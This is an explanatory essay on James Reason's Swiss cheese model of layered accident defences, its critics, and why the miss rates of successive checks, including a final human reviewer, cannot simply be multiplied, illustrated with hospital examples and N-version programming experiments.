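# Layered defences against accidents and the reliability of the final human reviewer

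## The layered-defence model of accidents

The layered-defence model explains accidents in systems that put several imperfect checks between a danger and the people it could hurt. For example, suppose a patient has a damaged left knee but the referral letter says "right". AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry on a US government patient-safety site, lists three checks that could still prevent surgery on the wrong knee. Hospitals have conventions for showing left and right on X-rays and scans. The surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient. In the operating room, staff go back to the medical record and check the mark.

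The surgeon will cut into the healthy knee only if all three checks fail for the same patient. This can happen through ordinary lapses. The scan carries no side marker. The surgeon is running late and signs the knee named in the letter without asking the patient. In the operating room, a nurse compares the mark with the letter and finds that they match.

A *defence*, or layer, is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, whether a device, a rule, an automated check or a person. The surgeon's failure to ask is an *active failure*, an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system that has an immediate effect. The overfull clinic timetable that made the surgeon late is a *latent condition*, a weakness that design, management or maintenance created earlier and that stays hidden until something triggers it. A defence's *miss rate* is the share of real errors it fails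 to stop. If 100 wrongly marked patients reached the operating room and the check there caught 95 of them, its miss rate would be 5%. The *final reviewer* is the person whose approval is the last defence before a result takes effect, in this case whoever gives the go-ahead for the first cut.

Much of this vocabulary comes from James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester who wanted to know why disasters happen in places full of safety equipment.

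### Pathogens, planes and holes

Reason studied trivial mistakes before he studied disasters. In the early 1970s he absent-mindedly spooned cat food into his teapot (Flight Safety Australia, *The absent-minded professor who made a safer world*, 2025), and he later had staff and students keep diaries of similar slips. He wrote little about organisations in his early work. *James Tootle Reason*, a British Academy memoir by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), dates the start of this change to January 1987, when Reason gave a seminar at Exeter and talked afterwards with Barry Turner, a sociologist who had analysed ten years of British accident inquiries. Turner and his colleagues urged Reason to include organisations in his account.

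In the same year Reason published a short article on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. He separated the operators' active failures from what he called "latent errors" in design, organisation and management. He compared the latent errors to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without falling ill until stress or a toxin triggers illness.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, drew several conclusions from comparing latent failures to pathogens. The more pathogens a system holds, the more likely it is that some combination of them will meet the right trigger. People high up in an organisation have the most opportunity to introduce them. Nobody can foresee every trigger, but someone with enough access and knowledge can look for the pathogens beforehand. Reason thought safety specialists would do more good by looking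 for pathogens than by trying to prevent active failures. He wrote that the idea was "far from being a workable theory" and would be of little value if investigators could recognise pathogens only after the accident.

The other half of the model came from nuclear engineering, where *defence in depth* means using several successive safeguards so that no single failure endangers the public. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the concept to the trenches of the First World War, and its use as a leading idea in nuclear safety to the 1950s. According to *Defense in depth*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the people responsible for the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War feared an explosive release of radiation and set up multiple "lines of defense". These included trained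 operators, so people counted as a layer from the start.

John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, introduced Reason to this way of thinking. The two had met at a 1981 conference on human error. *Good and bad reasons*, a 2020 history of the model by Larouzee and Le Coze, dates the first diagram to an evening in 1987, when the two men sketched it on a napkin in a pub. Reason was struggling with a book at the time and felt that he could not explain what goes wrong in a system without first saying what ought to go right. "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes," he recalled.

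### From a boardroom decision to an accident

In his 1990 paper, Reason listed five elements that every hazardous technology needs to produce its output, such as electricity, chemicals or journeys. He drew them as planes, one behind another. Each can fail in its own way, and problems in one pass to the next.

1. Decision makers are the system's designers and senior executives. They set goals and divide money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. Some of their decisions will prove mistaken even in the best-run organisation. Reason expected short-term conflicts to go production's way, because spending on output has fairly certain results and brings quick, clear feedback. Feedback about safety is patchy and often deceptive, and may become compelling only after a major accident.
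2. Line management carries the decisions out, department by department. A bad decision at the top can turn into understaffing in operations, gaps in training, or shoddy work in maintenance.
3. Preconditions are what good work requires: reliable equipment and a skilled, alert, motivated workforce. When managers fail to supply them, people work under time pressure, or without understanding the system. The links run many to many. Poor training can produce several bad preconditions, and time pressure can have its source in several departments.
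4. Productive activities are what people and machines actually do. Unsafe acts, meaning errors and violations, happen here. Reason thought it futile to chase them one at a time, since a single bad precondition can provoke an enormous variety of them.
5. Defences are the safeguards that keep an unsafe act from causing injury or damage.

Very few unsafe acts do any harm, because a defence normally stops them. An accident happens only when several causes coincide and open a path through every layer, a path Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity". Many of the gaps come from latent failures in the organisation or in the defences themselves, and the rest come from local triggers.

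The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 shows how the parts of the model combine. Management was pressing hard for a tight docking schedule at Dover, and the crew was overworked and understaffed. After a series of active failures, the ship left harbour with its bow doors open. It was also nose-down in the water because an unusually high tide had coincided with unsuitable docking facilities. Reason classed the ship's trim as an atypical system condition, which can act as a local trigger.

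Reason held that each cause in such an accident is necessary and none is sufficient. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins uses a legal term for this, calling every failed barrier a "but-for" cause because the accident would not have happened without that failure. He adds that any accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, such as the victim coming to work that day, so an investigator should pick out those that somebody could control. The argument is strongest for the defences themselves, because if a working defence would have stopped the error, its failure was necessary. It is weaker for earlier causes. A tired crew might have left the doors open even under a relaxed timetable, and Reason wrote only that management pressure "compounded" the oversight.

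Operators can also create holes in several layers by themselves. The Chernobyl test plan called for the emergency core cooling system to be off, and the operators later removed the reactor's remaining defences as they improvised to deal with its growing instability. Layers can therefore fail together, which greatly affects any estimate of how safe they are.

### What the nuclear figures can support

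Reason supported his emphasis on latent failures with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Its analysts had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events received in 1983 and 1984.

| Category | Share of the 387 root causes |
|---|---|
| Human performance problems | 52% |
| Design deficiencies | 33% |
| Manufacturing deficiencies | 7% |
| External causes | 3% |
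| Other or unknown | 5% |

Reason added the first three rows and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made, but that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. He did not show how he calculated the 8%, but it fits one line of the finer breakdown. "Failure to follow procedures" accounted for 16% of the human performance problems, and 16% of 52% is a little over 8%. Deficient procedures or documentation accounted for 43% of these problems.

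The figures support his main claim, that most of the causes analysts found lay away from the control desk, but less strongly than a quick reading suggests. Eight per cent of causes comes to about 32, and if each belonged to a different event, operators would have helped start nearly 18% of the 180 events. The result also depends on where an analyst stops asking why. If an operator turns the wrong valve because nobody explained the system, the analyst could easily put the cause under "lack of knowledge or training", which made up 18% of the human group. The data also come from a single industry, nuclear power, and cover significant events, a wider class than disasters.

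The gap is even larger for the question of human review. The reports do not count the faults that operators noticed and corrected before anything reportable happened, so they cannot be used to work out how good operators were as a defence. A group that initiated 8% of the causes could have either a high or a low miss rate.

### From planes to Swiss cheese

Reason kept redrawing the diagram through the 1990s. A 1993 version has a second path directly from management decisions to the defences. Larouzee and Le Coze attribute this path to his reading of accident reports, such as the one on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which persuaded him that a catastrophe could occur without any active error. Hopkins makes the same point about the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, arguing that the crews did nothing unsafe and that managers made the fatal decisions before launch.

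In Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, only hazards, defences and losses remained in the main picture. The organisation had moved into a triangle underneath, as the source of the holes in the defences. On Wreathall's advice, Reason had also renamed "latent failures" as "latent conditions", because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error. For example, a hospital may have had good reasons for a clinic timetable that left such a weakness.

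The Swiss cheese image came from Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, who was struck in the early 1990s by the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings. His bureau was also an early user of the model. An investigator quoted in Flight Safety Australia says Australia was the first country to apply it in an aircraft accident investigation, after a Monarch Airlines crash in 1993. Reason took up the image fully in the *British Medical Journal*, writing for doctors who knew less about human factors than pilots or nuclear engineers did. The image was already in circulation. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) quotes the safety expert Ron Westrum, who told a US advisory committee in April 2000, five weeks after the journal article, that he had once watched six conference speakers in a row show Swiss cheese diagrams.

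People who knew Reason date the model differently. Pidgeon and colleagues date it to his 1990 book, while Wreathall (2025), in *Professor James T. Reason C.B.E. 1938-2025*, dates it to his 1997 book. The date depends on whether one means the planes with holes, the simplified row of barriers, or the Swiss cheese image.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a journal article, is the version of the model most people know. It notes that, unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in a defence are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". An accident becomes possible when holes in many layers line up for a moment.

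Active failures and latent conditions open holes in the defences for different lengths of time. Active failures usually have a short-lived effect; for example, the surgeon who forgot to ask one patient asks the next. Latent conditions can make errors more likely, through fatigue, understaffing or time pressure, and they can also leave lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Because lasting holes stay open, an accident can happen whenever short-lived holes in the other layers line up with them.

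Accounts differ on how far chance determines whether the holes line up. Perneger summarises the model as having holes that open and close at random. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argued that culture reaches every part of an organisation and is therefore well suited to creating lined-up gaps and keeping them open. If he was right, the layers are not independent.

### Where the person stands

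In this model, the same person can be both a source of failure and a defence against it. In the 2000 article, Reason defines active failures as the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or system. Surgeons, anaesthetists, pilots and control room operators are such people, and he also lists them among the defensive layers, alongside alarms and automatic shutdowns. He had noted in 1997 that the productive and protective parts of a system are often very hard to tell apart, and gave pilots and train drivers as examples.

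The surgeon with the late-running clinic can be either a source of error, by signing the wrong knee, or a defence, by stopping to ask the patient. The nurse in the operating room who finds that the mark and the letter agree did not create the error. Failing to catch it is still an active failure, but its only effect is to leave a hole in the last layer.

Reason thought people's protective role was undervalued. Managers usually see human variability as something to eliminate. Research on organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control and nuclear aircraft carriers, led him to call people's adjustments to changing events one of a system's most important safeguards. His 1990 paper describes how, when an air traffic controller has too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gather round without being asked and watch for danger. If they see it, they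 point at the screen, hardly speaking, and they leave once the load has eased.

Those colleagues come because they can see that the controller is overloaded. A final reviewer often has no such cue, because the results arrive one after another and most of them are correct. The latent conditions that produce errors upstream, such as too little time, too few staff or an alarm that has been wrong before, affect the reviewer too. Elaborate defences can also make it harder to see what is happening inside the system.

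Pidgeon and colleagues draw from the model the practical rule that a complex, high-risk system should never degrade to the point where a single barrier is the only protection against disaster. The final reviewer is the only remaining barrier against any error the earlier checks missed, and usually cannot tell which cases contain one.

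## What the model explains and what its critics reject

The layered-defence model explains why everyday mistakes so rarely end in serious accidents. It also gives investigators a reason to look past the last person involved. If a hospital dismisses the surgeon who marked the wrong knee for surgery but keeps the overfull timetable, another surgeon will eventually do the same. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, show how strong the habit of blaming the last person is. They cite an analysis of 27 major aviation accidents, which found that investigators had named the pilots or crew as the main cause in 26.

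Few of the model's critics want to return to that habit. The critics complain that the diagram misrepresents how causes combine, so that people who trust it will look for the wrong things.

### Falling dominoes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, regards the model as an old theory drawn in a new way (*Safety III*, 2020). In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, pictured an industrial injury as the last of five falling dominoes. The first four were the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and the accident itself.

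1. In a chain-of-events model, each event is necessary and sufficient for the next. Moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit somebody.
2. Putting barriers between the events, such as a screen around the tank, does not change the kind of model. The failure of a barrier is one more event in the chain.
3. The Swiss cheese model is a chain of this kind, with holes for events and a heavy emphasis on workers' errors.
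4. Such chains leave out much of what causes accidents in complex systems, including pressures that weaken every barrier at once.

She concludes that the model is too simple to guide prevention. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also groups the two models together, listing both as chain-of-event models.

Hopkins denies that Reason's model is a chain. In a row of dominoes, the causes are sufficient, so the fall of the first brings down the last if nothing else changes. The barrier failures in Reason's model are only necessary, or "but-for", causes. When one barrier fails, the next is normally expected to hold and stop the sequence. Hopkins adds that Heinrich himself did not hold to his domino model for long, since he admitted a few pages later that a person with faults may never act unsafely and that a fall may injure nobody.

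Hopkins is right that one hole is not sufficient for the next. If it were, every unsafe act would end in disaster, and the model is meant to explain why so few do. He also has a good answer to the charge about workers' errors, since Reason traced those errors back to the organisation. Leveson adds that design errors seem to be missing, which fits the 2000 drawing, but Reason's 1990 scheme put designers among the top decision makers.

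The distinction between necessary and sufficient causes does not address the objection that shared pressures can weaken several defences at once. Two defences are *independent* if knowing that one missed an error does not change the chance that the other misses it. Leveson holds that the slices in the model are supposed to be independent and that real barriers almost never are. Her example is the chemical plant at Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical stable, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn what the scrubber missed, and a water curtain behind both. After demand for the product fell sharply, the company cut costs by halving the operating and maintenance crews and turning off the refrigeration. The scrubber and the flare tower were out of service for lack of maintenance.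 Engineers call the failure of several defences for the same reason a *common-cause failure*.

Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, "but this is not the fault of the model". In his main text he writes that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and that the reasons lead back to the organisation, possibly to only a few causes. Leveson's account of Bhopal is nearly the same, but she and Hopkins disagree about whether the picture helps anyone see how such accidents happen. The drawing in Reason's 1997 book puts the organisation underneath the slices, so an investigator could draw a line from one budget cut to every hole. The best-known drawing, from 2000, leaves the organisation out, so Hopkins's defence works better for the one in the book.

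### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, short for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. A thermostat is a simple example. Every controller needs a *process model*, a set of assumptions about how the process works and what state it is in. Controllers sit in a hierarchy. A regulator sets rules for a company and receives reports from it, and the company does the same with its operating staff.

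On this account, many accidents begin when a controller's process model stops matching the process. In one of Leveson's examples, spacecraft software registers a landing too early and shuts off the descent engines. In another, the Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw, the flight computers treated the aircraft as still airborne and prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust. She points out that the crew and the software both followed their instructions. A defender of Reason could still fit the software's design flaw into his diagram as a hole and call it a latent condition, but this gives an engineer little help in finding the next such flaw. STAMP at least lets engineers ask in advance what information a controller needs to act safely and how that information could be missing or wrong.

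STAMP can also represent circular causes. Budget cuts reduced the space shuttle programme's purchasing power by 40% in the decade before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Because no accident followed immediately, the cuts looked harmless. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch, and that pressure lowered the priority of safety work. The Swiss cheese model shows defences at one moment, so it cannot show how repeated success weakens one of them.

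Hopkins sees nothing wrong with STAMP and finds it very similar to Reason's approach. The two are similar in scope, since both extend from the operator up to senior management. They differ in how they treat feedback, which matters a good deal for a final reviewer. A nurse who checks the mark on a patient's knee against a mistaken letter has a wrong model of the patient, and nothing in the procedure will correct it.

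### Newton's laws and the use of hindsight

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, criticised the Swiss cheese model on more philosophical grounds in his 2015 book *Safety Differently*. Hopkins quotes him as writing that the model "reifies" old ideas from Descartes and Newton about cause and effect. Under Newton's third law, every action has an equal and opposite reaction, which Dekker takes to mean that every effect needs an equal cause. He argues that small, banal features of normal work in organisations can grow into enormous disasters, so a model built on Newton's ideas must mislead.

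Hopkins replies that Newton's third law has nothing to do with the size of consequences. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the trigger pushes back on the finger with equal force, whether or not the bullet kills anyone. Reason also did not require great accidents to have great causes, and many of his examples involve tired crews and missed checks. Dekker also associates the model with treating human error as the end of the explanation, and Hopkins has the stronger argument here too. If an operator misreads a badly lit dial, a user of Reason's model would go on to ask about the lighting.

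Dekker's point about prediction is harder to dismiss. He argues that nobody can know enough about a workplace to say what must happen next, so working backwards from an accident to its causes has little value. Hopkins again replies that investigators are looking for necessary causes, which they can find without being able to predict anything.

This is only partly true. An investigator who says that a question to the patient would have prevented the wrong operation has to judge what the surgeon and the nurse would have done in a case that never occurred. Recommending the question for future patients also means expecting everyone to keep doing their own checks. Hopkins says that good recommendations "could be expected to reduce the likelihood" of similar accidents, which is a modest forecast.

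Hopkins's reply to Dekker also leaves an earlier version of the criticism unanswered. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Dekker argued in 2006 that people who think of a system as a set of separate parts will try to perfect each part and never examine the whole. Hopkins responded only to the passages on Reason's model in the 2015 book.

The hindsight criticism applies to identifying holes as well as predicting accidents. Bracco and Ivaldi argue that a risky condition often becomes visible as a hole only after it has contributed to an accident. Beforehand it may look like normal or even good work. In 2009 the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines to bird strikes just after take-off from New York. Controllers suggested returning to LaGuardia airport, but the crew landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. Violations count as holes in the model, but this departure from instructions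 saved the passengers.

Hopkins argues that knowing the outcome distorts judgement when a court or an employer is deciding who was negligent. When the purpose is prevention, he calls hindsight a virtue because it shows people what those involved could not see. But hindsight can bias explanations as well as blame. Bracco and Ivaldi describe how people who know the outcome find it harder to imagine other outcomes, and so see one causal explanation as the only plausible one.

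Cases in which somebody found the holes in time are better evidence against the charge. According to Leveson, an audit two years before the Bhopal leak listed all the deficiencies that led to it, but nobody corrected them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test revealed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

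These cases show that people can see some holes in the defences before an accident, but not how well an audit separates dangerous plants from safe ones. The books cover plants that had disasters and leave out those that had equally bad audits but no disaster. Reason had said that his idea would be worth little if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident. Answering that concern would require a count of the warnings that no accident followed.

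### How people read the picture

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model from its history. They say critics attack the 2000 drawing and ignore the others. A 1995 version ran from top to bottom, had double-headed arrows for feedback, and described an accident as a loss of control, which closely resembles Leveson's view. However, Reason soon dropped that version, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no publication that took it up. The 1995 version is therefore good evidence of what Reason thought, but it doesn't show much about what users of the model learn.

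They also point out that Leveson misread the model in 2011, when she wrote that its final event is an operator's unsafe act. The final event is the accident. They consider the model systemic because it includes senior decision makers, and they see its rivals as different metaphors with their own strengths and weaknesses. They also suspect that some critics wanted to build reputations or sell consulting work. Reason had similar interests, as he spoke at more than 280 conferences and ran a consultancy with Wreathall that worked for British Airways and British Petroleum. These interests don't affect whether an objection to the model is correct.

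Reason defended the model by saying that it had to be useful. He agreed that no experiment could refute it and said he had never intended it as that sort of scientific theory. But because the model fits every possible accident, a hospital cannot use it to determine whether three checks are enough. His defence also means that the model should be judged by how people use it.

The best evidence on how people interpret the model is Thomas Perneger's survey, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. He showed the 2000 drawing, without its labels, to people recruited at a healthcare quality conference and through related websites, and they ticked the statements about it that they agreed with. He analysed the answers of the 85 who said they were quite or very familiar with the model.

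| Statement that fits the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in defences against error | 64% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 31% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |

On average, respondents' answers matched Perneger's reading of the model on 15.3 of 23 statements, against 11.5 expected by chance. This score overstates their understanding, because 12 of the statements did not fit the model and leaving one of those blank counted as a correct answer. A person who ticked nothing would have scored 12. Of the 11 statements that did fit, respondents ticked only 5.3 on average. Some may have ticked only the best answer to each question, which would make them look more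 confused than they were. The respondents were also volunteers, and the answer key was Perneger's own. Even so, fewer than a third of self-described experts could find the active error in the drawing, so two colleagues who both refer to the Swiss cheese model may easily mean different things by it.

Perneger first marked "a health care professional" as a wrong description of a slice. He reclassified it as ambiguous after other experts advised him that a person can be a barrier if preventing errors or harm is the main part of their job, as it is for a final reviewer. Only 14 of the 85 respondents had ticked this item.

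### Defences that create hazards

Perneger counted "adding a slice" as a correct way to make a system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow would have objected, because he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are a normal product of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Small failures in such a system will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. A new safety device adds parts and connections, and may tempt managers to run the system harder, so it can make the system less safe.

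Leveson describes how this can happen in aviation. Software wrongly detects a stall and commands a descent, the surprised pilots try to climb, and the conflicting actions endanger the aircraft.

Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that Reason turned Perrow's thesis into the problem of holes lining up. If so, he kept the coincidence of failures but lost most of the interaction between components. Accounts of Chernobyl show the difference. Reason described operators who removed the reactor's defences one after another. Kroll and colleagues describe operators who insisted that they had followed procedure, and an accident caused by interactions between components that were working as their designers had expected. The first account would lead an investigator to look for missing barriers, and the second to examine the reactor's design.

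Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but give two good reasons to doubt that such accidents are inevitable. First, they reject the idea that disasters come from interactions nobody could have foreseen, because in the cases they studied, people knew the hazards and failed to act on them for political, economic or organisational reasons. Second, they cite research on organisations that stay safe with unreliable equipment by watching small irregularities closely and having people cross-check one another. Bhopal also gives little support to Perrow's argument. Its many safety devices failed largely because of poor design and neglect, and having fewer of them would not have saved anyone. What remains of his argument is a warning that a new defence has drawbacks as well as benefits.

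Li and Thimbleby (2014) proposed a "hot cheese" model, in which the layers are dynamic and active, and more defences may cause more hazards. CHI+MED, a research project on medical devices, presents the model as a way to expose bad design, which it considers hard to see in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Suppose a hospital replaces handwritten prescriptions with software that blocks dangerous doses. The software is a defence, but if its menu lists two drugs with similar names next to each other, a doctor can now pick the wrong one with a single click. The hot cheese model is more realistic than Reason's because it allows a layer to cause an accident as well as fail to stop one, but it still gives no method for deciding whether a particular layer does more good than harm.

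Kroll and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI. The AUC in their title measures how well a model performs on a test. They observe that developers mostly try to make AI safe by improving and testing components, for example with benchmarks or filters that block harmful output. But harm can occur even when every component meets its specification, so good test results cannot establish that the system is safe in use. One of their examples is software that US health providers used to select patients for extra care. The software used the cost of past treatment to judge how ill somebody was. Because Black patients had less money spent on them for equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs. A reviewer who compared its cost predictions with the actual bills might have found nothing wrong.

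Kroll and colleagues want developers to look for risk in the structure of the whole system, including who profits from a quick release and whether anyone with bad news has the power to stop it. They briefly dismiss the Swiss cheese model as one in which failure is "assumed to be random". This is unfair to Reason, who thought that a poor culture could line up the holes and keep them open, but it fairly describes how many people read the drawing. Their main argument does not depend on this criticism. The argument is weakest on remedies, because past disasters show that structure mattered but not how much any particular change would help. They acknowledge that a company cannot install a safety culture with predictable results. Official devil's advocates, for instance, have little effect when colleagues treat their dissent as a formality.

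Both the critics and the defenders end up asking whether the state of one layer changes the next, which the drawing cannot settle. Hopkins admits in his footnote that barriers are sometimes so interdependent that the collapse of one brings down the rest, and cites his own book on the Gulf of Mexico blowout, where this happened. Leveson mentions a case in which an earlier defence weakened a later one by doing its job. An autopilot compensated so well for a failing aircraft engine that the pilots noticed nothing until it could no longer compensate, and by then they had too little time to work out what was wrong. The drawing gives each slice its own holes, whatever happens in the slice before it, so it cannot show whether a nurse who can see the surgeon's signature on the knee reads the record as carefully as she would if the signature were not there.

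## Why the miss rates of layers cannot simply be multiplied

People often estimate the safety of a layered system by multiplying the miss rates of its layers, which is correct only if each check is as good at finding the errors that earlier checks missed as it is at finding errors in general. Usually it is worse at finding the missed ones. For example, if one check misses 10% of errors and the next misses 20%, the product is 2%, so the two together seem to stop 98% of errors, but they usually stop fewer. Similarly, a hospital is less safe than its three checks suggest if a nurse reads the record less carefully because she can see the surgeon's signature.

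Suppose a hospital's software checks every prescription for wrong doses, and a pharmacist approves the ones that pass. A wrong dose reaches a patient only if both of them miss it. The probability of this is always

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(pharmacist misses | software missed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the pharmacist's *conditional miss rate*, meaning the final reviewer's miss rate on the errors that all earlier defences have already missed. If the pharmacist and the software are independent, her conditional miss rate equals her ordinary miss rate, and the formula reduces to a simple product. With more layers, each new one contributes its miss rate on the errors that got past all the others.

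The hospital can measure the pharmacist's ordinary miss rate by giving her a sample of wrong prescriptions. But that rate is the wrong one to use for a final reviewer, because the errors that reach her are only those the earlier checks missed, not a representative sample.

### Shared difficulty and changed judgement

Some wrong doses are easy to spot, such as ten times the usual amount. Others are hard, such as a normal adult dose for a patient with failing kidneys, when the kidney test is in another part of the record. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot, and the software misses 2% of these and the pharmacist 4%. Of the hard half, the software misses 18% and the pharmacist 36%. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Out of 10,000 wrong prescriptions, the numbers that get through are as follows.

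| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prescriptions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Software misses | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Pharmacist misses too, working as usual | 4 | 324 | 328 |
| Pharmacist misses too, if she relaxes after a pass | 8 | 540 | 548 |

With the pharmacist working as usual, 3.28% of the errors reach patients, not 2%. The software has removed nearly all the easy errors, so 900 of the 1,000 that remain are hard. The pharmacist is as good at her job as before, but she misses 32.8% of the errors that get past the software.

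In the last row, she also checks less closely because she knows that the software has passed every prescription in front of her. She misses 8% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones, so 5.48% of all errors get through and her conditional miss rate is 54.8%.

Shared difficulty accounts for 128 of the 348 extra errors, and those 128 would occur even if the pharmacist knew nothing about the software. Changed judgement, which researchers study by giving people wrong machine advice, accounts for the other 220. The two causes have different remedies. If the hospital hid the software's result from her, the total would fall from 548 to 328 at best. Getting below that would require software that is better at the errors she finds hard.

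### The difficulty model

The theory of shared difficulty comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Proponents hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why even separate teams should be expected to make related ones.

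Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain the idea with flight control software. Landing in turbulent wind shear is harder for a programmer to handle correctly than level flight in calm weather. If one program fails on some input, that input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. The two programs' failures are therefore not independent overall, even if the teams never communicate and the failures are independent on each particular input.

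The same paper carries the model over from writing programs to finding faults in them, which makes it a model of checking. Let a(i) be the probability that one check misses error i, and b(i) the probability that another check misses it. If the two work separately, they both miss that error with probability a(i) × b(i). Averaging over all errors gives

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

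The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one check to catch tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the prescription example, the software's miss rate is always 8 percentage points above or below its average, and the pharmacist's is 16 points above or below its own, in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.08 × 0.16 = 0.0128, and adding 1.28% to 2% gives 3.28%.

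Eckhardt and Lee considered the case where both checks are of the same kind, so a and b are equal. The covariance is then the variance of a, which cannot be negative. Repeating a check therefore does worse than the simple product, unless every error is equally hard to catch. If two pharmacists like the one above worked separately, 6.56% of errors would get past both of them, rather than the 4% given by the simple product.

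Littlewood and Miller (1989) allowed the methods to differ, which makes a negative covariance possible. Suppose the hospital buys software that compares every dose with the kidney test. It misses 2% of the errors that the pharmacist finds hard and 18% of those she finds easy. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but only 0.72% of errors now get past both. If the software missed 50% more errors of each kind, its average miss rate would be 15%, and 1.08% would still be all that got past both. A less accurate check whose weaknesses differ from the pharmacist's can therefore reduce the errors that get through much more than a more accurate check that shares her weaknesses.

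Littlewood and colleagues admit that such a result may be unlikely for programs written by different teams. They find it more plausible for fault-finding methods, since testers already mix these in the belief that each will catch what the others miss. Mixing methods is also fairly safe because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* points out, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even when the covariance is not negative.

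The model has an important gap for human review because it assumes that, for any particular error, the pharmacist's chance of missing it doesn't depend on what the software did. This is false if the pharmacist relaxes when the software finds no error. An engineer could then estimate the covariance perfectly from separate tests of the software and the pharmacist, and still predict a combined miss rate of 3.28% when the real rate was 5.48%.

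### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, had earlier run the best-known test of independence with John Knight. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

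Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. At their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed.

A program can fail far more often on the tests that another program fails than it does overall. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 0.09% of all the tests, but it failed every one of the 323 tests that program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed. Multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates would have predicted less than one joint failure in the whole experiment.

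The shared faults came from the problem itself. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed the fault on a poor grasp of geometry. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

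The experiment covered a single small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method still attacked the work, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Replications have been more persuasive than that exchange. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, calls the finding robust and says that experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which used models from several companies and wrote in three programming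 languages. The agents produced 48 acceptable programs. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 81 pairs, programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

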